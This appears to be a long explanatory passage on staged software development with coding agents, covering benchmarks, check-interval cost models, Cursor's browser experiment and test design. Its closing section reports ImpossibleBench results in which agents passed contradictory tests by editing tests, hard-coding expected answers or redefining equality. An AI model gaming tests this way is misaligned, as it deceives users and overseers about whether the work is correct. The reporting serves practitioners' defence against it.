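If agents do worse on code that agents wrote, its structure is only one of several possible reasons. *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, by Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026), presents a benchmark called SWE-STEPS that illustrates how hard it is to isolate the cause. The benchmark uses sequences of pull requests from real Python projects. In one condition, the agent started every request from the developers' code. In the other, it worked through the sequence in one long conversation and built on its own code. The main comparison covers 15 sequences with 80 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.25% of the requests in the first condition and 43.75% in the second. The other four models' scores fell by between 7.5 and 20 percentage points.

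The agents' code was also more complex than the developers', as measured by Sonar's code analyser, SonarQube. In one project, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests, but SonarQube's estimate of technical debt rose sharply at the end, so code can pass every test while its structure gets worse.

However, the code's structure doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Shastry and colleagues had a model classify the 45 requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in the long conversation. In 20 of them, the agent had gone back to an earlier request. In one, the user wanted a bug fixed in how the data library pandas reads JSON files. The agent saw passing tests from a request two steps back, mistook them for the current task and worked on that feature again. Tidier code would not have prevented this, though a fresh session might have.

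*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The request, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times, and every attempt began in a fresh session so that earlier conversation would not affect the comparison. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

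Agents completed the new request 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2 points). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. When the tests for all earlier changes must also pass, the gap is 14.0 points, with success rates of 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

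Most of this drop came from inherited defects. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests for an earlier change before the next request arrived. On that code, agents completed the new request 7.6 points less often than on the developers' code. This effect is much smaller than the 43.6 points from FeatureArc, perhaps because the requests are smaller and more than a quarter of them don't depend on the earlier changes.

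Only the remaining pairs bear on structure, because in them the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. There were 619 of these after the researchers excluded requests that the earlier code had already fulfilled and a few that they couldn't evaluate. Agents passed all the tests, old and new, in 57.0% of attempts on their own code and 54.3% on the developers'. The confidence interval for this difference of 2.7 points runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so Pan and colleagues conclude that any disadvantage from building on the agents' own code is at most half a point. If only the tests for the new request count, the difference is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. This second interval allows for a modest disadvantage, so it seems safer to say that the study found no clear harm than that it ruled harm out.

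Agents also spent about the same effort on both kinds of code. When they succeeded on both, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on their own code. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of the earlier code, including its size and complexity, and none predicted when that code would hinder the next request. But they had only 36 cases of hindrance to analyze, so they could have missed a real effect.

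### A study that found a disadvantage

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, got a less reassuring result from a similar comparison. They deleted the contents of selected functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them. The new code had to pass the project's existing tests but could not already solve a follow-up task. The same model then attempted that task on both the agent's version and the original human version.

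In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did worse on the agent's code than on the human version, by as much as 13.1 points. In 454 cases, a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64.3% of those successes were on the human version. The average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for restructuring existing code.

Here too, the complexity and length of the earlier code did not predict which version would work better. But when the agent's version checked its input or handled errors differently from the human version, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human version of the discount function might stop with an error when it receives a negative quantity, while the agent's version returns zero. If no test covers negative quantities, both versions pass, but an invoice stage that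 relies on the error works only with the human version.

The agent's function behaves differently from the original in a way the tests didn't check, which is arguably not a structural problem. A test for negative quantities would have caught the difference, but tidying the code would not have. Such differences also explain only a small part of the results. A language model traced 20.6% of the failures it examined to them, and Patel and colleagues haven't identified the cause of most of the others.

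The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A loss of about four points on bug fixes is close to the limit of what Pan and colleagues' data allow for the new request alone. Pan and colleagues' tasks were also smaller. The developers' own changes had a median length of 17 lines and were usually in one file, whereas Patel and colleagues found their largest loss on a benchmark of longer changes across several files. Patel and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

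Both studies may be biased towards human code. The projects are public, so the models may have seen the developers' versions during training and find them easier to extend as a result. Pan and colleagues argue that this familiarity would also have put models at a disadvantage when extending agent-written code that passed its tests, and they found no such disadvantage. Patel and colleagues can't make this argument, because their agents did have a disadvantage when extending code that passed its tests.

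### If agents do all the maintenance

Some of the traditional reasons for tidy code concern people, who lose track of long functions and tire of reading duplicated ones. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds. One might therefore reply to these worries that structure matters much less once agents maintain the code, provided the tests keep passing. Pan and colleagues come close to this position, advising practitioners to protect later work by keeping the earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift.

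For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of repositories in which both versions behave the same but one is much messier. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 problems in the cleaner version and 2,825 in the messier one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

The agent's pass rate was the same on clean and messy code. On clean code, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The pass-rate result is more credible because Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code-quality tool SonarQube and would presumably have preferred to report that clean code makes agents succeed more often. The small reductions in tokens and repeat visits do suit the company.

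These results support the reply for a single change. An agent that has to add one feature to messy but correct code seems to succeed about as often as on clean code, using slightly more resources. The results are much weaker evidence about long projects. Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks don't build on one another, and Pan and colleagues stop after three changes, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. The main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote took eight stages to reach a complexity of 92. To measure how much such a function hinders later work, researchers would have to extend a clean version and an eroded version of the same correct program through many more stages, and none of these studies did so.

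Keeping the tests passing is also harder than it sounds. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some of the names that the library used. The project's developers had defined those names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the places that its task required. Its version passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third change, the module contained newer code that used the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed for a reason unrelated to the request. The example is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers had written the newer code to fit their own solution. But people and other agents often add code to the same project, and a narrow fix that passes today's tests can fail when they do.

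Finally, the reply only works if nobody needs to read the code. Someone who has to approve a change to that 240-line function, or take over when the agent is stuck, will have the same trouble with it that programmers always have. The five studies don't show how much trouble, because they all gave the later work to agents. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on the agents' code, but decided they couldn't feasibly recruit enough developers.

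## Deciding how much to build between checks

The wholesaler can check the billing program after every stage, after every second stage, or only at the end. Frequent checks take time and delay the agent, while rare ones let it build more code on an error. Only checks that can stop the work matter for this choice, because a failing test doesn't help if the agent gets its next request before anyone reads the result.

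### How success falls with each stage

Suppose an agent passes its first stage with probability p₁, and passes each later stage with probability p if everything before it has passed. The chance that n stages in a row all pass is then:

p₁ × pⁿ⁻¹

With the 62.7% and 70.1% that Wang and colleagues measured in FeatureArc, the formula estimates the completion rate well for two-stage features but greatly overestimates it for longer ones. It gives 15% for five stages, while agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more.

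Length alone doesn't explain this gap. Some of those features had as many as ten stages, but the formula still gives 2.6% at that length. Agents also didn't get worse at later stages when every earlier stage had passed.

The long features were probably harder from the start. A success rate of 1.5% after five stages implies that agents passed each stage only about 43% of the time. These features count for little in the 70.1% average because it leaves out every stage after a run's first failure, so features on which agents fail early contribute few stages.

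The 1.5% is uncertain because it comes from two successful runs out of about 130, on 13 tasks. Grok 4.7 produced both. Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of these features, although its stage rates of 83.6% and 79.2% imply 33% for five stages. For a long project, it seems wise to treat the product of the stage rates as an optimistic estimate.

### Why a gate needs a way to repair

A gate that blocks the next stage saves the work of building on a failed one, but the feature still won't work unless somebody repairs the failure. If the team repairs a share r of failed stages before continuing, each stage's success rate rises from p to p + r(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the FeatureArc rates.

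| Failed stages repaired | 2 stages succeed | 5 stages succeed | 10 stages succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 15% | 3% |
| 15.4% | 51% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 69% | 43% | 19% |
| 80% | 87% | 72% | 53% |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | 86% |

The 15.4% repair rate comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team that built FeatureArc. In its benchmark, FeatureLoop, agents fully repaired that share of failed stages within two attempts. At that rate, gating all five stages raises success only from 15% to 21%. The other repair rates are assumptions. A team might reach 80% if a programmer takes over whenever the agent can't fix its own code.

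The table combines rates from two benchmarks with different tasks and partly different models, so it can't predict the result of a real project. FeatureLoop counts a stage as failed if any requirement so far is unmet, which may make its failures harder to repair than a single new error. The calculation also assumes that building on a repaired stage works as well as building on one that passed the first time.

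### Estimating the best interval

A simple cost model can help with the choice of interval. Suppose the team checks after every n stages, and let:

- C be the cost of one check,
- q be the probability that a stage contains an error the agent hasn't noticed,
- R be the cost of reworking one later stage that the agent built on such an error.

Checking costs C/n per stage. An error in the first stage of a batch affects the n − 1 stages after it, an error in the second affects n − 2, and an error in the last affects none. The average is (n − 1)/2, so the total expected cost per stage is:

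C/n + qR(n − 1)/2

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

n = √(2C / (qR))

Suppose a check takes one hour and reworking a stage takes two. If q is 0.3, close to the rate at which agents failed later stages in FeatureArc, then n is √(2 / 0.6), or about 1.8, so the team should check after every second stage. If q is 0.02, n is √(2 / 0.04), or about 7.

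The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. When q is 0.02, checking every seven stages takes 0.26 hours per stage, compared with 0.31 for every four stages and 0.33 for every fourteen. Larger errors in the estimate can waste more time. When q is 0.3, a team that checks every five stages spends 1.40 hours per stage, compared with 0.80 if it checks every two.

The formula assumes that errors are rare. If two stages in a batch are wrong, it counts the rework on later stages twice, although the team may only have to do it once. This overstates the rework when q is 0.3, but counting each reworked stage once still gives an interval of two. However, agents in FeatureArc did much worse after a failed stage, so q rises sharply within a batch after a failure, which favours shorter intervals.

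A more important assumption is that the check catches the error. Checking more often can't make up for a test that covers the wrong case, such as the one-item order.

Teams can also easily overestimate C. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read each stage, reading five stages together takes two and a half hours, so waiting saves no reading time. C should include only the time that a combined check saves, such as time spent setting up a test environment or getting a busy colleague's attention. For automated tests, C may be a minute or less. With C at one minute and R at two hours, n is below 1 for both values of q, so the team should run the tests after every stage. It can still run a check with a higher C, such as a trial with real customers, less often.

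### Whether late fixes really cost more

The value of R depends on how much more an error costs to fix when a team finds it late, which software engineers have long disputed. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) made famous the claim that the cost rises steeply. People usually quote a hundredfold increase between the requirements phase and the period after delivery. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili put the ratio at about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture could reduce it for large systems too, by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

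In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than resolving it soon after it arose. They suggest that delay may have added effort under older ways of working, and may now do so only in some kinds of project.

This seriously challenges the general rule, but it doesn't show that R is close to zero for coding agents. The projects followed the Team Software Process, in which people review their work often, so unusually few errors may have had time to do damage. The study also measured the effort of resolving the issue itself. Correcting the wholesaler's discount function may well take ten minutes at any stage, but R covers the tax and invoice code that the agent wrote to fit the wrong discount, which somebody also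 has to find and correct.

The experiments with agents allow a rough estimate of R. Suppose a failed stage takes four hours to repair. FeatureArc compared results within the same task and stage and found that success was 43.6 percentage points lower after an earlier failure. If the failure caused the whole difference, each later stage would need an extra 0.436 × 4 = 1.7 hours of repair on average. Pan and colleagues found a drop of only 7.6 points on their smaller changes, which gives 0.3 hours. If a check takes one hour and q is 0.3, the best interval between checks is two stages with the first estimate and five with the second. Even without Boehm's hundredfold increase, both estimates favor checking a ten-stage project before the end.

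### Asking for less at a time

How much to request at once is a separate choice from how often to check. The wholesaler could ask for discounts, tax and invoices in one message or in three, and check only at the end either way.

FeatureLoop offers some evidence for smaller requests. Feng and colleagues gave 12 models the same 61 tasks. Agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received the full specification at the start and had one session to build everything, and 51.6% when they received the requirements one after another, without reports of their failures. The final tests were the same, and all 12 models did better with successive requests, by between 5.0 and 19.7 percentage points.

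The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of request size. Agents that received successive requests also had more turns to work. Before each new request, the evaluator tested the program and left out of the request any part that already worked, which gave the agent some information about what was still missing. A wholesaler who sends three messages without looking at the program can't provide that information. Still, the result is a reason not to combine stages just because nobody plans to check between them.

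When the evaluator also reported failures and up to two corrections were allowed per stage, success rose to 64.1%. This used 47.2% more tokens, so checking and repairing uses more tokens than checking alone.

### Cursor's case against gating every change

Engineers at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found that strict gates could do more harm than good when many agents worked at once. Their test project was FastRender, a web browser that agents built from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on it for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

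The system originally included an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that the team removed it because it quickly became a bottleneck, with hundreds of workers waiting on a single agent. The system eventually peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour. An integrator that handles one change at a time and takes a minute for each can process only 60 per hour.

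Lin's team also tried requiring the code to be completely correct before every commit. A typo or a changed interface could then bring the whole system to a halt. Agents left their own tasks to fix the same problem, and many got in each other's way. The team therefore allowed small errors into the shared code and relied on other agents to correct them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant" but gives no figures. He suggests that such a system needs a separate clean branch, for which an agent regularly copies the code and repairs it before release.

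In the cost model, C was very large because one check could hold up hundreds of agents. The argument is much weaker for a single agent building one stage after another, because a check delays only that agent and no other agent tries to fix the same error.

The errors Lin describes are also unusually easy to notice. FastRender is written mostly in Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects many kinds of mistake. Lin called this a useful source of verification in an interview that Willison published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). The agents also had copies of the official web standards, and earlier in the project they compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones. When an agent changes an interface without updating the code that uses it, the next agent to compile the program gets an error message, whereas the wholesaler's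 10.08 produces none. Cursor's experience therefore supports tolerating errors that other agents will soon see, but q in the cost model counts errors that nobody sees.

### What outsiders found in the browser

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reports trying to build the browser soon after the first post and getting 34 compilation errors. The blogger found no version in the last 100 commits that compiled cleanly, and noted that Cursor had merged recent pull requests despite failing checks. The blogger also complained that Cursor had not identified any version known to work.

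The 100 failed commits are less damaging than they sound. At the system's peak rate, agents made that many commits in six minutes, and Lin admits that the shared code was rarely completely clean. The agents also seem to have compiled the code, though embedding-shapes suspected they never tried, since Lin describes hundreds of them compiling at once and overloading the disk. The state of the latest version is harder to excuse. Anyone who tolerates errors during the work needs a point at which somebody removes them, and Cursor published the code without a version that had passed such a check.

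Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's, noted on 19 January that Cursor seemed to have fixed the failing checks and missing build instructions within the previous day. He built the browser and opened Google's home page and his own website. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, though some buttons had the wrong style and a large plus sign floated near one of them. Lin's claim that agents can clean up a snapshot before release is therefore plausible, although Willison doesn't say whether agents or people made these repairs.

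A clean build wouldn't show that the design was sound. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, who called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought its design could never support a real web engine. He didn't object to using AI for such a project, but wanted much more human involvement.

Lin concedes part of this point. The first version of the browser, which did not run JavaScript, had an architecture unsuited to a full browser, and he blames the initial instructions. The agents also used outside libraries for parts they were supposed to write themselves, because nobody had told them which libraries to avoid. Neither problem causes a compile error that would lead the next agent to fix it. In a later run, the agents split the code into many separate parts. This left the program badly broken for a time,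 but Lin says it was returning to a working state within a few days.

Cursor's main answer is that it never meant people to use the browser. Lin says the company expected imperfections and wanted to study how large numbers of agents work together. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). This is a fair defence of the experiment, because a broken research browser harms almost nobody and its engineers can throw it away. But for the same reason, we can learn little from Cursor's choice about software that handles other people's money.

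### A rule for choosing

The cost model treats all stages alike, but some need a check much sooner than others. Before a stage begins, the team can decide when to check it. A sensible rule is to check it before the next stage starts if several later stages will depend on it, if an error could cause serious harm before anyone noticed, or if its effects would be hard to reverse. For other stages, the team can use the interval from the formula. This rule is a judgement drawn from the evidence above, and no experiment has compared it with other rules.

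In the billing program, the discount function should pass a check before the agent starts on tax, because the tax, invoices and report all build on it. Decisions that affect all later work, such as how the program stores amounts of money or the architecture of Cursor's browser, should also be checked before the agent continues. Checking the layout of the monthly report can wait, since nothing else uses it and anyone can change it later.

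The code that sends invoices to customers needs a check even though no later code depends on it, because rolling back the code doesn't recall an email or return an overpayment. The check must come before the program first runs on real customer data, which may be earlier than the next planned gate. A prototype that the wholesaler will use for one demonstration and then delete may need no gate.

A team starting with a new agent or codebase doesn't know q, so it should check every stage at first and lengthen the interval slowly. If 20 stages in a row pass a thorough check, the 95% upper limit for q is still about 14%. With a one-hour check and two hours of rework per stage, that limit justifies checking every three stages. It would take about 150 clean stages to lower the limit to 2% and justify an interval of seven, and that record might not apply to a new model or a different kind of task.

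## Writing the requirements and tests for each stage

The one-item test will pass no matter how often the wholesaler runs it. A check can only find an error if its author chose inputs and answers that expose it, so much of the work is done before the code is written. Somebody first writes down what the stage must do. Someone who hasn't seen the code then writes tests from that description, and the agent's code has to pass them. If the agent writes the code first, the requirements and tests can easily describe whatever the code happens to do.

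### Acceptance criteria and the interface contract

For the discount stage, the wholesaler could write four acceptance criteria:

- The program adds up the lines, takes off the discount and rounds the result once, to the nearest cent. Half a cent rounds up.
- Twelve items at 0.99, each on its own line, with 15% off come to 10.10.
- An order without any lines comes to 0.00.
- A negative quantity produces an error, and the program saves nothing.

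The first criterion states the rule, and the second gives an order whose total would be different under the likely misreading. The wholesaler can find such an order by thinking of how a hurried reader might get the rule wrong, then looking for numbers that expose the mistake. Two items at 0.98 would also work, because the correct total is 1.67 and rounding each line gives 1.66. The last two criteria cover unusual input, which Patel and colleagues found agents often handle differently from the original programmers.

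The interface contract specifies what other code needs to know. Here it might define a function named `discounted_total` that takes a list of lines and a percentage, returns an amount with two decimals, and reports "quantity below zero" for a negative quantity. Without a contract, an independent tester would have to guess the function's name. The contract can leave everything else open. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a specification describe what the program does but not how.

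*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for writing specifications, plans and tasks. It warns that agents often fill gaps in a request with their own assumptions and have trouble noticing that information is missing. It also notes that the specification is the only thing a developer can review before any code exists. The wholesaler can judge these four criteria without knowing how to program.

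To find gaps before coding starts, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two language models and comparing their programs' visible behavior. If one program rounds every line and the other rounds once, the specification was unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because two models may misread it the same way. The paper also advises keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. This is a rule of thumb, and a complicated tax stage may need more.

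A method that takes less work is to ask two people to read the text and list its requirements separately. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 sets of instructions in *SpecPath* and had to rewrite four because repeating one requirement could seem to cancel the others.

For a change to a large existing program, an agent can also compare the specification with the code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an agent that did this in 14 separate sessions, averaging 35 minutes each. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of files known to be affected by the change grew from 110 to 160. The last session found nothing to correct. This is one self-reported case, and part of the count is an estimate because some records were lost. An agent that finds no more errors may also have missed some. Still, about eight hours of checking seems reasonable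 if it finds 50 affected files that the first draft left out.

### Keeping one current specification

People rarely state every requirement at the start. They try the program, change their minds and add details, so the requirements end up scattered through a long conversation.

In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured what agents lose in such conversations. They turned 20 machine-learning papers into coding tasks. The agent received either the whole paper at the start or about 60 requests that began with a vague idea and gradually revealed the same design. They scored how faithfully the final code implemented 371 parts of the designs and how much it reused modules the agent had built earlier. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Claude Code scored 0.53 with the paper and 0.41 with gradual requests. Codex scored 0.55 and 0.48.

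In one task, the agent correctly built a module that updated three quantities. When it later assembled the final program, it bypassed the module and dropped one of the three updates. A test of the module alone would still have passed. Across the runs with gradual requests, the pass rate of the agents' own tests was a weak indicator of how closely the code followed the design.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the gradual requests explicitly stated only about two-thirds of the parts on average, and the agent had to infer most of the rest. Some of the loss may therefore come from unclear requests rather than from the agent forgetting what it was told.

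The result also seems to conflict with FeatureLoop, in which Feng and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks when they received the requirements one after another. But FeatureLoop has two to eight stages, and each later request adds definite requirements to the earlier ones, whereas Yan and colleagues' requests include alternatives and revisions. Revealing requirements in stages may therefore help, as long as somebody settles each requirement before the agent builds it.

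Yan and colleagues also tested a remedy called ProjectGuard, which keeps a record of design decisions and code structure outside the conversation and gives the agent a summary before each request. On Claude Code, this recovered 90% of the loss in how faithfully the code implemented the parts, and the number of parts implemented with full faithfulness rose from 118 to 181. Codex had lost almost nothing on that measure, so it gained mainly in reusing earlier code. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of ProjectGuard's components.

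A team can get some of the same benefit from a text file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises rewriting the decisions, constraints, interfaces and open questions from a discussion as one specification, then restarting from it. If the wholesaler first asked for rounding on every line and later changed the rule, the file should contain only the new rule.

The harm from leaving an old instruction in the conversation is less clear. Wu and colleagues gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through four other histories, in which the user repeated, split, replaced or cancelled instructions. The agents read the whole history before coding. They met the requirements in 78.8% of runs with the direct version and 78.7% with the others.

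However, in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are sensitive to how a requirement reaches its final form. Chance could explain much of this figure. If every attempt had a 10% risk of failure whatever the wording, about 34 of 100 cases would include at least one failure in four attempts. The study also covers only five tasks. A current specification is still worth keeping, if only so that testers and new agent sessions can refer to it.

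If the new program replaces an old one, the old one can supply some of the requirements. In *SpecFirst* (2026), an agent tries out an existing program and describes its behaviour in a file before another agent starts coding. The wholesaler could do this with an old billing spreadsheet, but should read the resulting file carefully, because the agent will record the spreadsheet's errors too.

### Writing the tests without seeing the code

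The person or agent session that writes the tests should receive only the specification and the contract. The agent that wrote the code can't do this well because its tests may repeat any mistake it made in reading the specification. In building FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues had one agent write the tests and another write the reference code, in separate workspaces, from the same specification. If only one agent makes a mistake, the code will usually fail the tests.

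Even in a new conversation, a tester who can run the code can copy its output into the tests. Giving the tester a folder that contains only the specification and the contract is safer.

Two sessions of the same model may still misread a sentence in the same way, so a person should work out the expected answers for the most important criteria by hand and put them in the specification. Once the specification lists 10.10 as the expected answer, neither session has to interpret the rounding rule to get that figure right.

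Tests can also require things that the specifications don't mention. Wang and colleagues scanned FeatureArc's tests for names missing from the specifications, because an agent can't reliably guess them. They also tried out 100 candidate tasks and still had to remove five because their final tests required unspecified behaviour.

Before the agent starts the stage, somebody should run the new tests on the existing code and confirm that they fail. After the stage, they must pass. A new test that passes before the stage may be checking something the program already did, or may not be running the intended code. Wu and colleagues ran into several such problems while preparing their tests. Some tests had incomplete names, so the researchers changed the program that runs the tests to report a failure whenever it finds no tests. In another task, the tests ran a second copy of the software instead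 of the edited one. A wholesaler with the same problem could correct the discount function and see no change in the test results.

Every test of a new function fails before the function exists, so that failure is little evidence that the test is good. A slightly better check is to run the tests against a placeholder that returns the undiscounted total. Any discount test that passes on the placeholder is too weak.

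Every earlier test should also keep running. In FeatureLoop, the researchers rechecked requirements that had worked, and 11.4% of them failed at a later check. If the wholesaler changes a rule, someone should update the specification first and then the test. The coding agent shouldn't edit an old test just because its new code fails it.

At least one test per stage should follow the route a user takes. For the discount, that means entering an order on the screen the sales staff use and reading the total on the invoice. A direct test of `discounted_total` can pass while the invoice still uses an older function. In most of FeatureLoop's failed runs, the agent skipped the user's route or tested a stand-in for it.

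### What each kind of check can find

Example tests are only one way to compare a program with its requirements. The main alternatives find different errors.

| Kind of check | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and static analysis | Missing functions, wrong parameters, values of the wrong kind | Plausible wrong amounts, such as 10.08 | Declaring types and sorting out false alarms |
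| Example tests | Wrong answers on chosen inputs | Errors on other inputs | Working out each expected answer |
| Property-based tests | Inputs that break a stated rule | Errors that the rule allows, and inputs that the test never generates | Finding a strict enough rule |
| Comparison with a trusted program | Differences on the same inputs | Errors that both programs share | Obtaining the other program and explaining intended differences |
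| Mutation testing | Weaknesses in the tests | Features that nobody built or tested | Running the tests once for every planted fault |
| Formal proof | Any violation of the formal specification | Errors in that specification and anything outside it | Writing the specification and the proof |

**Types and static analysis.** A type specifies the kind of value code accepts or returns, such as an amount of money or a percentage. Static analysis looks for errors without running the program. Both are quick enough to use after every edit, and they catch many broken interface contracts, which were a common reason FeatureArc's hidden tests would not compile. Like the contract itself, they can't determine whether the correct result is 10.08 or 10.10.

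**Example tests** are easy to read and explain, but the author has to think of the right example. The rounding error shows up in the twelve-item order but not in the one-item order.

In a **property-based test**, the test author states a rule, and a tool generates many random inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the discount, the test adds up the lines of each random order, takes off 15%, rounds the result and compares it with the program's answer.

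Nobody has to think of the twelve-item order. If an order has two lines and all price endings in cents are equally likely, rounding each line gives the wrong total exactly a quarter of the time. The chance that twenty such orders all miss the error is only about 0.3%. Many tools then reduce a failing order to a simpler one, such as two items at 0.98, which makes the cause easier to see.

The rule matters as much as the number of inputs. It is true that the discounted total must never exceed the undiscounted one, but testing that rule would not reveal the fault here, because the faulty function satisfies it. Testing a million orders with one line each would not reveal it either. If the tester thinks that every line needs rounding, the rule will contain the same error as the code.

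A rule can sometimes avoid this last problem by comparing two results from the same program. Twelve items at 0.99 should cost the same whether they appear on one line or twelve. The faulty program charges 10.10 for one line of twelve items and 10.08 for twelve lines of one item each, so the test fails even though no one has calculated the right answer.

The wholesaler could compare the new program with the old spreadsheet, which it already trusts, by running last year's orders through both. The orders are realistic input, and nobody has to work out the expected answers beforehand. The comparison works best when the new program should behave exactly like the old one. If the discount rule has changed on purpose, someone has to separate the intended differences from the errors. If the spreadsheet also rounds every line, both will give 10.08 and the comparison will miss the error.

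**Mutation testing** checks how well the tests detect faults. A tool or a person plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. Suppose someone plants four faults in a correct discount function, so that it ignores the discount, charges 15% of the price instead of 85%, never rounds, or rounds every line. The one-item test catches only the first three, while the twelve-item test catches all four.

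Mutation testing can help even when the code is already wrong. The agent's function rounds every line, so someone could change it to round only once. The one-item test passes on both versions, which shows that it can't distinguish them. The wholesaler can then look up the rule to find out which version is right.

Mutation tools mostly make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and may never make this one, so it helps to plant a few likely misreadings by hand. Wu and colleagues planted faults that each broke one requirement and left the others intact. One of these faults turned out to contain no change, so the faults need checking too. The method can also be slow. If the tests take 30 seconds to run, testing 200 planted faults takes 100 minutes.

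**Formal proof.** A formal proof shows that a program meets a mathematical specification for every input the specification covers, and another program checks each step of the proof. A faulty program can still have a valid proof if the specification is too weak. Nobody can prove that the agent's function meets a specification that requires the result to equal 85% of the sum, rounded once, but the function has a valid proof if the specification requires only that the result lie between zero and the undiscounted sum.

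Language models can now write some of these proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. These figures are a year old, and newer models may well do better. But the models were given the specifications, and the wholesaler would still need someone who could write or at least read one. A proof about the discount function also wouldn't show that the invoice uses that function.

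For most projects, it seems sensible to run type checks, static analysis and example tests at every stage, and to add property-based tests wherever a rule involves calculation. Mutation testing is most useful for code that many later stages depend on. Proof is easiest to justify for a small, stable piece of code whose failure would be very expensive.

### How agents exploit the tests they can see

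An agent that has to pass a set of tests may find a way to do so without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. For example, if the description implied that the answer was 2, a changed test might expect 3. The instructions told agents to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

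GPT-5 passed 76% of such tasks taken from real software projects when the researchers had changed a single expected value. On short, self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, and some redefined when two values count as equal.

These figures are relevant to a team whose tests contain mistakes. If the wholesaler still has an old test that expects 10.08, an agent could pass it by adding a special case for twelve items at 0.99. The figures don't estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary features, because the tasks they come from had no honest solution.

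Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only kept ordinary performance high and prevented edits, but agents could still write special cases.
- Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. On similar tasks from real projects, they only reduced it from 66% to 54%.
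- Letting the agent stop and ask for human help reduced that 54% to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), suggests that visible tests remain a poor guide, although it measures something broader than cheating. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

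Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Among programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. For some programs over 25,000 lines, the gap was 100 points, meaning the agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and letting agents keep working on the visible tests did not reliably close them.

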